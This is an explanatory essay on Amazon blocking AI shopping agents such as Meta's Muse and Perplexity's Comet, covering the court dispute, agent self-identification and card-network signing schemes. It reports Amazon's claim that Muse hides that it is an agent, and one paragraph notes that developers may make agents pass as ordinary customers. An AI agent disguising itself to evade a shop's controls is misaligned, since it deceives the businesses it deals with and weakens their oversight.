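The August ruling didn't require Amazon to admit any agent. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use.

According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and copies data from their accounts. When Meta launched Muse, it said that the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage. Constantin doesn't report any independent test of either company's claims.

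Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, because a shop can't properly investigate a suspicious order without knowing whether a person or an agent placed it. But identifying itself doesn't get an agent in. Modern Retail (2025) found that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the agent that fetches live information for ChatGPT. Such a rule only catches agents that give their real name. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI too. If agents that identify themselves can't get in, developers have a reason to make theirs look like ordinary customers.

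### Whose customer is it?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. This is a fair point about businesses that resell a shop's service. A shop also has to deal with the customer when an agent orders the wrong size. Amazon adds that agents skip the personalised suggestions on its pages.

Amazon also has money at stake. SiliconANGLE suggests that it could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue if people stop looking at its pages. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools and advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). One of those tools, "Buy for Me", is an experimental agent in Amazon's app that buys from other retailers (PYMNTS, *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping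 Agents Expand*). By Amazon's own standard, those retailers should be able to refuse the agent.

Both motives are probably real, and outsiders cannot tell from a block alone which one led to it. Amazon could make its security case more convincing by publishing how often agents place fraudulent or mistaken orders compared with people.

The dispute could also affect other tools. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, two civil liberties groups, urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. EFF, a digital rights group that took the same side, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. If a customer's permission were not enough without the shop's, a shop might be able to use the same laws against the maker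 of a password manager or a price-comparison tool.

### Agents that nobody has approved

Perplexity accuses Amazon of gatekeeping, but lists run by card networks could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If many shops switch on a rule that admits only agents registered with Visa or Mastercard, those two companies will in practice decide which agents can shop. Large developers can afford to register with both and pass whatever checks they require, but a student who writes a good shopping agent may not be able to.

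Open-source agents that people run on their own computers have a more basic problem, because a signature identifies a developer only while the developer's key stays secret. If the key comes with the program, anyone who downloads the program, including a thief, can sign as that agent. The developer could instead run a server that signs requests, but would then have to pay for it and would learn where people shop. Alternatively, each user could have a key, but that would require an enormous directory and someone to vet every user.

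Shops still have good reasons to want a short list. Few could investigate every agent themselves, and card networks already deal with payment fraud. Visa says it is working with standards bodies and wants its protocol to work alongside others. Web Bot Auth doesn't depend on card networks, so a shop could keep its own list of public keys and add an independent agent that had behaved well.

A shop could also give agents different levels of access depending on how much it trusts them. The protocol already separates browsing from paying, so the shop could let unknown agents read product pages at a limited rate but require the customer to complete the checkout. A stolen card would then be no easier to use than it is now, and the agent could still compare kettles across many shops, which is most of the work of buying one.

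This wouldn't help with jobs inside an account, such as returning a faulty kettle or finding an old order, which have to be done at the shop that holds the account. Amazon matters a great deal here because Yang and colleagues found it among the most popular sites for Comet's agent. For these jobs, the shop would have to decide whether to trust an agent already logged in as its customer, and a signature from Visa would identify only the agent's maker.
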